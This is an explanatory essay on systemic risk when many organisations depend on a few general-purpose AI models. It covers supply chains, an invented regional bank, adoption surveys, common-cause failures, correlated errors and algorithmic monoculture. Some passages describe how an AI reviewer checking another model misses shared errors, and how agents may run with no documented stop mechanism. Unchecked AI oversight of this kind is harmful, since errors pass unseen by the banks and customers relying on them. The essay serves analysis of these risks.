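# How separate decisions to adopt AI add up to shared risk

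## How one AI model comes to sit inside many organisations' work

A general-purpose model is an AI model, such as a large language model, that people can use for many tasks its developer did not choose. The same model can answer a bank's customers, summarise a medical record and write software. Few organisations train such models. The rest get one from a developer, a company that trains general-purpose models and supplies them to others. Many get it through other companies. For example, a cloud company resells the model to a software firm, which builds a product on it and sells that product to a bank or a city government.

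Each organisation makes its own decision to buy AI, usually choosing one product for one purpose. Across an economy, these decisions can leave a large amount of work dependent on a few models. A fault in one model, even one nobody has found yet, could then affect many organisations on the same day, as could an attack on the model or its sudden withdrawal. The severity would depend on how many other organisations use the model and what they use it for, and a buyer usually doesn't know either.

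### From the developer to the user

In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) treat the AI supply chain as a network of organisations. They call one organisation upstream of another if it provides something that materially enables the other's AI work, and they call the recipient downstream. Chip makers such as Nvidia and TSMC are far upstream. Cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure rent out the computers on which developers train and run their models. Firms that build applications are downstream of developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the organisations and people who use those applications are further downstream. An integrator is any organisation that connects a model to a product or workflow, for its own use or for customers. A software vendor is an integrator, and so is a bank whose programmers connect a model to the bank's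 own systems.

Many companies hold several positions in the chain, so it is less orderly than the word suggests. IBM trains its own models, but according to one entry in Cen and colleagues' data, it rents models from OpenAI when a client's application needs a larger one. An IBM client could therefore depend on OpenAI without having a contract with it. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, also trains models, and according to another entry, it accesses OpenAI's models through a Microsoft Azure licence.

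The layers exist because they save money. Cen, Hopkins and colleagues argued in *Downstream AI products benefit (and suffer) from access to upstream AI* (2023) that a general-purpose model does the expensive part of the learning once, so the maker of a hiring tool needs far less data and computing power than if it started from nothing. Competitors then have to use such models too, since a model built in-house would probably perform worse. But developers update their models, sometimes without notice, and occasionally discontinue them, and the makers of every downstream product have to adapt. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) gives the example of a flaw in an update to GPT, OpenAI's model family, that spreads to countless downstream components.

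These links can be partly mapped. Cen, Gailmard and their co-authors began with searches on 36 model developers, had a language model extract relationships from more than 13,000 public documents, and identified about 9,700 organisations. When they checked 50 entries by hand, 45 matched the source in every field, four had sources they could not check, and one gave the wrong status for a deal. The map's entries therefore look mostly accurate, but its gaps matter more for tracing shared dependence. Private deals do not appear, and coverage is thinner for organisations further from the large developers, such as a regional lender whose contract for loan software is unlikely to make the news.

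### Four routes into a workflow

A model can enter an organisation's work through a direct connection to the developer's service, a feature that an existing software vendor adds, staff who start using a tool without being asked, or an agent with permission to act.

To connect directly to a model, an organisation's programmers write software that sends text to the model developer's computers and receives a reply through an application programming interface (API). They choose the model themselves, so they know which one they are using. Typically a manager approves the spending and a security team considers what data will leave the organisation. Small firms seldom build their own tools. In a Goldman Sachs survey of graduates of its US small-business programme, 12 per cent of the owners who use AI had custom-built solutions, 54 per cent used AI features inside software such as QuickBooks, and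 86 per cent used standalone chatbots, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026).

An existing vendor can add an AI feature to an organisation's software without the organisation buying anything new. In January 2026 Anthropic became a Microsoft subprocessor, a company that may handle customers' data on Microsoft's behalf, and Microsoft set out to turn on Anthropic's models by default in its office software for most commercial customers. The models are off by default in the European Union, the European Free Trade Association countries and the UK, where Microsoft also provides a separate setting for Word, Excel and PowerPoint. Government clouds do not offer them. Elsewhere, a customer gained a new upstream supplier unless its global administrator, who controls the organisation's Microsoft account, opted out. Customers also can't identify the model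 from the name on the invoice. Microsoft says its Researcher tool, for example, can draft a report with one model and refine it with another.

When staff start using a chatbot on their own initiative, there are fewer records of it. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compared American surveys from the end of 2025: about 18 per cent of firms reported using AI, while about 41 per cent of individuals reported using generative AI for work. Much of that gap comes from firm size, because large firms adopt more and employ more people. Weighting firms by number of employees raises the share using AI to 32 per cent, according to the Census Bureau working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026). The remaining difference is consistent with some unapproved use but does not prove it, because the surveys asked different people different questions. Employers may also have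 no rules on AI use. Among small-business owners using AI in the Goldman Sachs survey, 74 per cent had no formal policy on employees' use, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). The 2,473 respondents had all chosen to attend the same business programme, so they may not be representative of small firms in general.

An agent is a system, built on a model, that plans and carries out a series of steps with limited human involvement. It might read a mailbox, look up an account and send a reply. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Six were business platforms on which a deployed agent can start when an email arrives or a database changes, and then work without human involvement. For four of the 30, the researchers found no documented way to stop the agent.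 The person who approves an agent mostly judges which mailboxes and records it may access and which actions need a human's consent. HubSpot's Breeze platform, for instance, requires consent by default, but a customer can set up automatically triggered agents that run without it.

### A regional bank with five vendors

Fenmoor Bank is an invented regional lender that buys software from five vendors. It does not know that four of their products run on the same general-purpose model. The approvals in the table are also invented, but the administrator's setting follows Microsoft's practice.

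| Product | How the model gets there | Who approves it at Fenmoor | What that person judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer chat | The vendor connects directly to the developer | Head of customer service | Quality of answers, price |
| Loan-file summaries | The vendor buys the model from a cloud company | Vendor-risk officer | The vendor's finances, security and data protection |
| Office software | The vendor adds the model to a product Fenmoor already has | IT administrator | Whether to leave a setting on |
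| Fraud-alert agent | The vendor builds on an agent platform, which buys the model from the same cloud company | Head of fraud | Missed fraud, false alarms, the agent's permissions |
| Meeting notes | The vendor uses a speech model of its own | Office manager | Accuracy, price |

The chat vendor names the developer in an annex to its data-protection terms, and the office-software vendor names it in an online list of subprocessors. The loan-software vendor's papers mention only the cloud company, and the fraud vendor's papers mention only the agent platform. Nobody has concealed the overlap, but to find it, someone at Fenmoor would have to read all five files together and ask two vendors for more information, and one of those vendors would have to ask its own supplier. Staff who use a chatbot on their own initiative may also be using the same model, and none of the files record this use.

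The approvals further upstream are just as narrow. An engineer at the chat vendor picks the model for its accuracy, speed and price. The cloud company vets the developer, much as Microsoft assesses prospective subprocessors' security, privacy and compliance. All these people can do their jobs well without having to judge how much of Fenmoor's work, or the region's banking, depends on the model. Fenmoor's files couldn't show how much the region's banking depends on it anyway, because they contain nothing about other banks' vendors. The AI Agent Index describes a similar chain for agents, from model provider to agent builder to deployment, in which "no single entity bears clear responsibility".

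Fenmoor relies on the model's developer indirectly, through other suppliers, and has no contract with it. Regulators call a supplier in this position an nth party. Two companies stand between the bank and the developer for the loan software, and three for the fraud agent. The developer does not have to tell Fenmoor if it changes the model, and any warning has to come through those companies.

Exposure is the harm that a failure could do. Fenmoor's exposure to the model covers everything that could go wrong in all four products. Aggregate exposure is the total for Fenmoor and every other organisation that depends on the model.

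Concentration is the degree to which many organisations depend on few suppliers, and the same idea applies inside one bank. Economists often measure it with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of the suppliers' shares, which is 1 when there is a single supplier. If each of Fenmoor's five products counts for one fifth, the index by vendor is 5 × 0.2² = 0.20, the lowest value possible with five vendors. The index by model is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, because four of the products use the same model. Fenmoor has only the information needed to calculate the index by vendor.

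That arithmetic leaves out differences in criticality, which is how much harm follows if a given AI service stops or goes wrong. Fenmoor can do without meeting notes for a week, but a few hours without its fraud agent would leave payments either blocked or unchecked. The agent sorts 900 alerts a day, and the bank has moved nine of its twelve fraud analysts to other work since installing it. If the agent kept running but cleared the wrong alerts, it could do more damage than if it stopped. The agent became more critical when the analysts moved, months after the head of fraud had approved it, and there was no new purchase to prompt another review.

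Substitutability is how quickly and cheaply an organisation can replace one AI service with another. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention (2025)* points out that applications built around one model's peculiarities can be costly to move. Fenmoor's loan-software vendor has tuned its instructions to one model and would have to repeat its tests on thousands of old files before changing. The chat vendor could switch in an afternoon. Real products vary too. Staufer and colleagues found that nine of the 30 agents they studied let customers choose among developers, while Breeze selects the model automatically and supports only OpenAI's. Fenmoor cannot switch the model in any of the four products, but its vendors can. If they all have the same backup developer, though, switching would only move the concentration to that developer.

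### What adoption surveys count

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks businesses with employees whether they used AI in any business function during the previous two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 21.8 per cent for the period ending 26 July 2026 to 24.6 per cent by 4 October and 25.0 per cent by 1 November. These figures come from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of Census data by Kent Applied, a consultancy that sells AI services. Its winter and spring figures agree with the range of 17 to 20 per cent in the Bureau's own *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

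These figures depend a good deal on how the question is worded. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI in "producing goods or services", and in September 2025 about 12 per cent of firms with 250 or more employees said yes. Willison (2026) calculated in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that about 30 per cent of them said yes to the broader question by February 2026, and by early October the average over six surveys had reached 40.7 per cent. The Bureau changed the question again in October 2026, after an executive order required federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", so the November 2026 figure may not be comparable with earlier ones.

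Other surveys give higher figures, partly because they cover larger firms or survey executives. Across the OECD's mostly wealthy member countries, 20 per cent of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, compared with 52 per cent of those with at least 250, according to IT-Online's *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations* (2026). *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) found that 40 per cent of respondents at organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion reported scaling AI agents in at least one function, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22 per cent. Tinkoff and colleagues work for McKinsey, which advises companies on adopting AI, and their percentages are based on questionnaire respondents, a weaker basis than a representative sample of firms.

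None of these percentages measures dependence. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia and found that 69 per cent of firms used AI, yet the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Fenmoor would answer yes to the Census Bureau whether it had one AI product or five, and whether or not it still had its analysts. In the last survey before the October rewording, 9.6 per cent of firms did not know whether they used AI, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. The share rose to 13.9 per cent in the next survey, for reasons nobody has established.

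Evidence about shared models has to come from the products built on them. Almost all the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined rely on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini families. They warn that outages, price changes or a decline in a model's safety could affect many products at once. Their index counts products but does not record how many customers each has or what those customers use it for. A developer's share of market revenue would not fill that gap, because a company that spends heavily on a coding assistant adds more to the developer's sales than Fenmoor does with its fraud agent.

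## Why local risk assessments miss failures that happen together

A risk register lists what could go wrong in an organisation and scores each item for likelihood and for impact, meaning how much harm it would do. Many organisations score both from 1 to 5 and multiply them. Fenmoor, the invented bank with five vendors, gives its fraud-alert agent a 2 for likelihood, because the vendor reports about a 1 per cent chance of a serious failure in any month. The agent gets a 5 for impact, because payments depend on it. The product is 10 out of 25, which the bank's risk committee compares with the other scores on the list.

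Those scores may be right for Fenmoor, but they don't show whether other banks would be in trouble on the same day. Two events are independent if knowing that one has happened does not change the chance of the other. Much of the scoring assumes that failures at different banks are independent, although nobody at Fenmoor writes this in the register. The risk officer set the impact score by imagining the agent failing on an otherwise normal day, when the vendor's engineers are available and a neighbouring bank can lend a few fraud analysts. If ten banks lost the same agent on one morning, the engineers would be busy and the neighbouring banks would need their own analysts.

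The officer similarly assumes that backups fail independently. The fraud vendor keeps a second agent in reserve. Under that assumption, if each agent fails in 1 per cent of months, both should fail in only one month in 10,000. But both may run on the same model, so a fault in it could make both fail at once. The vendor also has another AI system review the agent's decisions. The officer counts this as a strong safeguard, although the reviewer may miss the same errors as the agent.

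Physical wear produces independent failures, so a spare part can greatly improve a machine's reliability. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that a spare doesn't automatically give the same protection against mistakes in a program's design. A copy of a program contains the original's mistakes. Hardware can share a design flaw too. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions an aircraft that crashed because one vibration affected all three redundant parts of a system.

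### One cause, ten organisations

A common-cause failure occurs when several systems fail at once because they share a component or a flaw. Reliability engineers can account for this with a simple model called the beta-factor model. Suppose each system has a chance q of failing in a given month, and a share β (beta) of those failures has a common cause. Then the chance that a common cause makes every system fail together is βq, and the chance that any particular system fails on its own is about (1 − β)q.

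If ten organisations each have a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given month, and they fail independently, the chance that all ten fail in the same month is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, which is effectively zero. If β is 0.1, the chance is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, or about once in 83 years. The chance that all ten fail separately in the same month adds almost nothing to that.

The ten registers would not change. Each organisation still fails in 1 per cent of months, and the ten together still average one failure every ten months. But the failures cluster differently. If β is 0.1 and Fenmoor's system is down, there is about a 10 per cent chance that the other nine are down as well.

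The model is crude because it assumes a common cause hits every organisation or none, while a real fault might hit six out of ten. The 0.1 is only an illustration. Fenmoor couldn't work out its own β, which can change whenever another bank's vendor switches models.

Testing helps little when failures are rare. To confirm that two systems fail together no more than once in 100 million runs, someone would have to observe several hundred million runs. Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently at such low rates. They also thought the informal arguments for independence were too weak to justify the assumption. Researchers have tested it at higher failure rates, where experiments are feasible.

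### Programs written separately

In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification without consulting each other, and a vote among the programs decides the output. Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. They gave one specification to 27 students at two American universities. Each student wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After every program passed 200 random tests, they ran all 27 on the same million inputs.

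Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of inputs, but on 1,255 inputs at least two programs failed together. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Four students had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can go wrong when a computer rounds numbers. Others had overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson attributed these mistakes to gaps in the students' mathematics, not to the specification, and every common fault in their preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities. They concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that it is useless, and they warned that other programming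 problems might give other results.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI. They used 69 combinations of five coding-agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce one program each, and 48 of the programs passed the 200 tests. In the million-input trial, at least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. The most common mistake, which appeared in programs from different companies' agents and in different languages, was to work out the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

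Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million inputs, from 387 for a single program to 131 across all 17,296 possible groups of three. More than half of the single-program average came from one bad program with 10,469 failures, which any two good ones can outvote. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs, which was also the number of inputs on which at least two programs failed together within each of the three languages. The vote therefore seems to have removed the separate mistakes and left the shared one. The trial covered only one specification, and Ron and colleagues did not test failures such as network outages, which could stop all three programs at once.

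### When one AI checks another

Correlated errors are errors that coincide more often than they would if each system erred independently. Suppose that Fenmoor's fraud agent mishandles a share p of its alerts, and that the model reviewing its decisions is wrong equally often. Their error correlation, r, is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. Then

P(both wrong) = p² + rp(1 − p)

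If the two errors are independent, the formula reduces to p². The other term is their covariance, the added probability that both occur because they tend to coincide. With p = 0.05 and r = 0.5, the result is 0.0025 + 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.026, roughly ten times the 0.0025 expected under independence. Fenmoor's agent handles 900 alerts a day and would make 45 mistakes. An independent reviewer would miss about two of them. With r at 0.5, the reviewer would miss about 24, catching slightly less than half of the agent's mistakes instead of 95 per cent.

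An r of 0.5 is close to what researchers have measured. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared AI judges on RewardBench, a benchmark for models that judge answers, and found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers. The correlation among judges from Google's Gemini family was about the same, at 0.40, so buying the reviewer from another company would have done little to reduce shared errors. Errors were less correlated between leading models and open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, than within either group. An open-weight reviewer is therefore worth considering, although the leading models were more accurate on this benchmark.

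Similarity also affects the marks that one model gives another. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, first needed a fair measure of similarity, because two independent models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will agree on at least 81 per cent of questions just by being right. Their measure is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

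The similarity measure is 0 when two models agree only as often as independent models with the same accuracies would. It counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives to each answer. The researchers then had nine models mark the written answers of 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84, and the relationship was weaker but still present after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One judge, the largest Qwen2.5 model, marked a small model from its own family as 71 per cent correct and a Llama model as 67 per cent, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the test.

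The same problem could affect the likelihood column of Fenmoor's register. If the fraud vendor used an AI judge to estimate the agent's error rate, the judge would have marked some of the agent's mistakes as correct because it makes the same mistakes. The vendor's estimate of 1 per cent would then be too low even for Fenmoor alone, without considering other banks.

### Shared parts

In this field, a monoculture exists when many decision-makers use the same system or systems built from the same parts. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that competing employers can end up worse off when they all use one algorithm. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) studied the people being judged, such as an applicant whom every employer rejects. They called this outcome homogenization and measured it by dividing the observed rate at which all systems fail the same person by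 the rate expected if the systems failed independently. If two lenders each wrongly refuse 10 per cent of applicants and their errors are independent, both will wrongly refuse 1 per cent. If both actually refuse 3 per cent, the measure is 3.

To test whether shared training data increases homogenization, they trained small groups of prediction models on German credit records and US census data. Within a group, either every model learned from the same records or each model had its own records from the same source. Sharing records usually, but not always, made the models fail the same people more often. The models' error rates were nearly identical in the two arrangements, so an assessor who checked each model's accuracy separately would have missed the increase in shared failures. In the census data, homogenization was also stronger for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit by race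 alone could have missed much of it.

Sharing a general-purpose model gave mixed results. In the image experiments, models were trained to detect whether a celebrity was wearing earrings or a necklace. Those built on CLIP, a shared image model, failed on the same faces less than models with no common starting point. Bommasani and colleagues had expected the opposite. They suggested that CLIP's much broader training data may have kept the models from picking up quirks of the celebrity photographs, which were the only training data for the other models.

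The way developers adapted the shared model also affected how homogeneous the outcomes were. A linear probe leaves the shared model unchanged and trains only a simple final layer for the new task, while fine-tuning trains the whole model further on examples of the task. Probing led to more homogeneous outcomes than fine-tuning for both images and text. In the text experiments, however, a method that left 99.92 per cent of the model's internal numbers unchanged produced outcomes about as homogeneous as those from full fine-tuning. So the proportion of a model that two products share is a poor predictor of how often they will fail together.

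### Different models, similar mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how far an organisation could avoid the problem by choosing a different model from its neighbours. They used answers from 349 models to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and from 71 models to about 14,000 questions on another. They also had 20 models rate 1,800 pairings of a CV and a job description.

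On the leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On the larger leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with about 13 per cent for random choice. These percentages describe only the cases where both models failed, so they are not values of r. Some wrong answers are also more plausible than others, which would make even unrelated models agree more often than random choice would predict.

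After adjusting for accuracy and other features, models from the same company agreed on slightly more of their mistakes, by about 2 percentage points on the 71-model leaderboard and 7 on the other. More accurate models had more similar errors even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. Comparing errors may therefore point to a dependence that does not appear in contracts or public documents, though it can't prove one.

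Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes grow more alike as the models improve. They compared each of 130 models only with models of similar accuracy from other developers. They found the trend across subjects, and harder questions explained little of it, but they could not establish its cause.

To see how such similarity could affect job applicants, Kim and colleagues simulated firms that each interview the quarter of applicants their model ranks highest. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of them may have been unsuitable for every firm, since all the firms had the same job description. When each firm could hire only one person, though, applicants who found jobs got jobs they liked better if the firms shared a model, because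 the favoured candidates had several offers to choose from.

Most of the models in these studies date from 2024 or earlier, but the 2026 measurements mostly show the same pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, well above the 0.1 to 0.3 it gives as typical for human forecasters. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the human range comes from earlier research. Events that nobody could foresee also raise the correlation, since they make every forecaster wrong in the same direction. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 small models estimate unknown quantities. Their errors correlated at 0.83, or about 0.65 on measures less sensitive to extreme values. Models from the same family were not detectably more alike than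 the others, and removing questions with doubtful answer keys made little difference.

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a result that does not fit the idea that better models always have more similar errors. Across 62 tasks, most models deviated in similar ways, with an average correlation of 0.90, but the two best performers, Claude and Gemini, had a correlation of only 0.12 with each other. With only 62 tasks, however, the usual margin of error around 0.12 stretches from slightly below zero to about 0.36.

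All these correlations compare models two at a time, which is enough for an agent and its reviewer but not for ten banks. For example, three checkers could each be wrong half the time, with no correlation between any two of them. If the number of wrong checkers on each case is always odd, all three are wrong together on a quarter of cases, but if it is always even, they are never all wrong together. The correlation between any two checkers is zero in both situations, so pairwise correlations can't show how often all three fail together.

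Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models from 21 providers were all wrong on the same 5.2 per cent of problems in a mathematics benchmark. No method of choosing among the 67 answers, including a vote, could have got those problems right. A standard calculation from the correlations between pairs of models predicted that all the models would fail together on 2.3 per cent of problems. The 5.2 per cent comes from 17 problems, so the true rate could plausibly be between 3 and 8 per cent.

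### What makes errors less alike

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) gives a mathematical account of when separate models stop failing together. If a person gets a wrong decision because of randomness in training, such as the model's random starting values, retraining on the same data with a new random start can help. But if the data contains nothing about people like them, only more independent data will help.

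Suppose one borrower in 1,000 belongs to an unusual but creditworthy group, and several lenders train their models on the same 1,000 records. There is a 37 per cent chance that the records include nobody from the group, in which case every lender may turn such borrowers away. With 5,000 records, the chance falls to 0.7 per cent. Now suppose instead that each lender has its own independent sample, and that a model trained on one sample has a chance q of misjudging a particular person. The chance that t lenders all misjudge that person is then qᵗ, which is 0.8 per cent for three lenders when q is 0.2. Cohen and colleagues prove these results for simple yes-or-no classifiers. A bank that adapts a general-purpose model starts with any gaps in the developer's data.

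Private data can still make some of a bank's errors differ from those at other banks. If Fenmoor's loan software looks up the bank's own repayment history before summarising a file, for example, the model has information that it lacks elsewhere. Fine-tuning on Fenmoor's old files could have a similar effect, which is consistent with what Bommasani and colleagues found when they compared fine-tuning with probing. Neither method removes deeper flaws in the model that the bank's own examples don't cover.

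Changing the prompt (the written instructions a model receives with each task) is cheaper and probably does less. In the estimation study of 15 small models, some models were run with different versions of the prompt, and differences between runs accounted for at most 11 per cent of the variation in those models' errors. Prompts can do more in a product where they determine which documents the model reads or when it must pass a case to a person.

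These changes can reduce shared risk only if they differ between organisations. Fenmoor's loan-software vendor may send the same tuned instructions to every bank that buys the software. The vendor would see this as customisation, but it would give the banks one more thing in common.

### From benchmarks to working systems

An r of 0.42 on a benchmark can overstate how often two real workflows go wrong together, because every model in a benchmark answers the same questions. Fenmoor and a bank in the next region see different customers, so a flaw in their shared model might affect them at different times. The two banks may also use different thresholds for sending a case to a person.

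The question format also affects how often models fail together. Both Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues relied mainly on multiple-choice tests, where models that fail have only a few wrong answers to choose from. Chen retested the models on a set of graduate-level science questions without the answer options, and found that they all failed on the same 12.7 per cent of questions, a higher share than with the options. One likely reason is that when dozens of models guess among a few options, some will be right by luck. Writing loan summaries for a bank is closer to the test without options.

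Benchmarks can also understate the danger, because they measure only whether answers are right. An outage at the developer would stop every product that uses the model, even if their prompts and data differ. An attacker who found wording that misleads the model could send it to every bank, which would remove much of the protection banks get from having different customers.

Measuring how correlated errors are in working systems would require error records from several organisations and the model each one used. Leaderboards already hold comparable data for benchmarks, and Kim and colleagues urge leaderboard operators to track how similar different models' errors are. Less has been done in hiring, where New York City requires audits of algorithms but Kim and colleagues describe the study of errors across several firms' algorithms as relatively unexplored.

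## Why each organisation's sensible choice can raise the total risk

Fenmoor Bank and a neighbouring bank each need a model for their fraud agents. Model A fails in 1 per cent of months, and each failure affects every bank that uses it. Model B fails in 2 per cent of months, independently of A. A failure costs each affected bank L. If both banks have a failure in the same month, payments across the region stop, and customers and shops lose a further K that neither bank has to pay.

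Fenmoor expects to lose 0.01L a month with A and 0.02L with B, whatever its neighbour does. It chooses A, and so does the neighbour.

| Models used | Banks' expected monthly losses | Expected monthly cost to everyone else | Total if L is $1 million and K is $3 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use A | 0.02L | 0.01K | $50,000 |
| One uses A, one uses B | 0.03L | 0.0002K | $30,600 |
| Both use B | 0.04L | 0.02K | $100,000 |

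Splitting the banks between the models adds 0.01L to their losses and cuts the cost to everyone else by 0.0098K, so it is better for society once K exceeds about 1.02L. B's only benefit here is that it differs from the other model, and having both banks use B is the worst arrangement.

Making the banks pay for the wider damage would only partly solve the problem. If each paid half of K, a bank that moved to B would bear the whole cost of the worse model but get only half the benefit, so it would move only if K exceeded about 2.04L. If K were between 1.02L and 2.04L, one bank could pay the other to move and both would gain. But they would first have to learn that they use the same model, and Fenmoor can't tell from its files which model its neighbour uses.

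Firms may even prefer to fail together. The Minneapolis Fed's *Too correlated to fail* gives the example of banks that have nearly all invested in Florida mortgages. If those mortgages default, the government has to rescue the banks because the whole system is in danger. A bank that had invested in New York mortgages would get no rescue if only the New York mortgages defaulted. Customers and regulators may similarly be more forgiving of a bank whose fraud agent failed on the same day as everyone else's.

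### A better algorithm and worse hires

The two banks cause harm only when a model fails. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that sharing an algorithm can also make ordinary decisions worse. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own interviewers or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same list. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list.

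The figures below are invented and use the Mallows model, one of the ranking models in the paper, in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it has in the wrong order. Suppose three candidates are worth $2,000, $1,000 and nothing a month to either firm. The interviewers put the best candidate first 57 per cent of the time, and the algorithm 60 per cent.

| How the firms rank candidates | Average monthly value of a firm's hire |
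|---|---|
| Both use interviewers | $1,241 each |
| One uses the algorithm | $1,277 with the algorithm, $1,229 with interviewers |
| Both use the algorithm | $1,236 each |

A firm does better with the algorithm whichever method its rival uses. But when both firms adopt it, both make slightly worse hires than if they had kept their interviewers.

The firm that hires second bears the loss. If both firms use the algorithm, that firm gets the second person on the list, who is worth $1,000 on average. Its own interviewers would have found someone worth $1,029, because a fresh opinion can correct some of the list's mistakes. Kleinberg and Raghavan call the underlying condition a preference for the first position. It means that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top person on either list is worth more on average than the second person on that list. A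 firm loses $29 by giving up the fresh opinion when it hires second, but gains $43 from the algorithm when it hires first, so adopting the algorithm makes sense.

Their other condition is that a firm prefers a less accurate rival, which is more likely to leave the best candidate available. If both firms had kept their interviewers, the second hire would have been worth $1,054. Sharing the algorithm instead lowers the value of the second hire by $54 and raises the value of the first by only $43.

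The general proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the interviewers. At that level of accuracy, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does better with its own interviewers. As the algorithm improves, it reaches a point where the firm would do equally well with either. Either choice leaves the firm worse off than if both firms used interviewers, because the algorithm makes the rival a stronger competitor. If the algorithm improves slightly more, each firm strictly prefers it, but both are still worse off than if they had both used interviewers.

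The losses in the paper's examples are small. In an example with three candidates, total value is about 4 per cent lower than with interviewers, and in another with three firms, each firm gets about 0.551 instead of 0.552. A much more accurate algorithm leaves both firms better off. In the Plackett-Luce ranking model, sharing an algorithm has no effect, and in one case with 15 candidates, a firm does better with its rival's ranking than with an equally accurate ranking of its own. Kleinberg and Raghavan warn that the harm could be hard to notice because no shock draws attention to it. Their result depends on competition for the same candidates, so it could apply to lenders looking for good borrowers, but not to banks that use the same model to take meeting notes.

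### Spreading risk in the same way

An organisation worried about depending on one supplier might spread its work across several. Banks spread their investments in a similar way, which can create a dilemma for their regulator.

Suppose two banks can each put their money into either or both of two investments. Each investment independently suffers a moderate loss in 7 per cent of years and a severe loss in 3 per cent. A bank that holds only one investment fails after either kind of loss, so it fails in 10 per cent of years. A bank that divides its money equally can survive one moderate loss. It fails only if both investments suffer moderate losses or at least one suffers a severe loss. This happens in 6.4 per cent of years, so each bank is safer if it divides its money.

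But if both do so, they hold the same investments and always fail together. Both then fail in 6.4 per cent of years, compared with 1 per cent if each had kept to a different investment. The regulator has to choose between making each bank as safe as possible and keeping the banks different enough that some survive. Survivors matter because they can take over a failed bank's business, and the damage usually grows faster than the number of failures. With L and K defined as before, different investments are better for society once K exceeds about 1.33L.

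Using several AI models can also raise the total risk. If every bank sends half its work to model A and half to model B, each bank may survive some failures of either model, but a failure too serious for the unaffected half to make up for will hit every bank at once. *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation* (2026) therefore studies giving different models to different farms rather than averaging several models' predictions on one farm. It calculates the threshold at which shared recommendations become too risky and tests the calculation with nine model families on data from five Moroccan cereal systems. The results are sensitive to how much the farms' shared errors harm others, how concentrated the errors are and how closely the models depend on one another.

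### Precautions that depend on other people's precautions

Organisations also decide how much to spend to protect themselves. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) analyses this choice using the example of two airlines deciding whether to screen luggage for bombs. Screening protects an airline from the bags it checks in itself, but not from bags transferred from the other airline.

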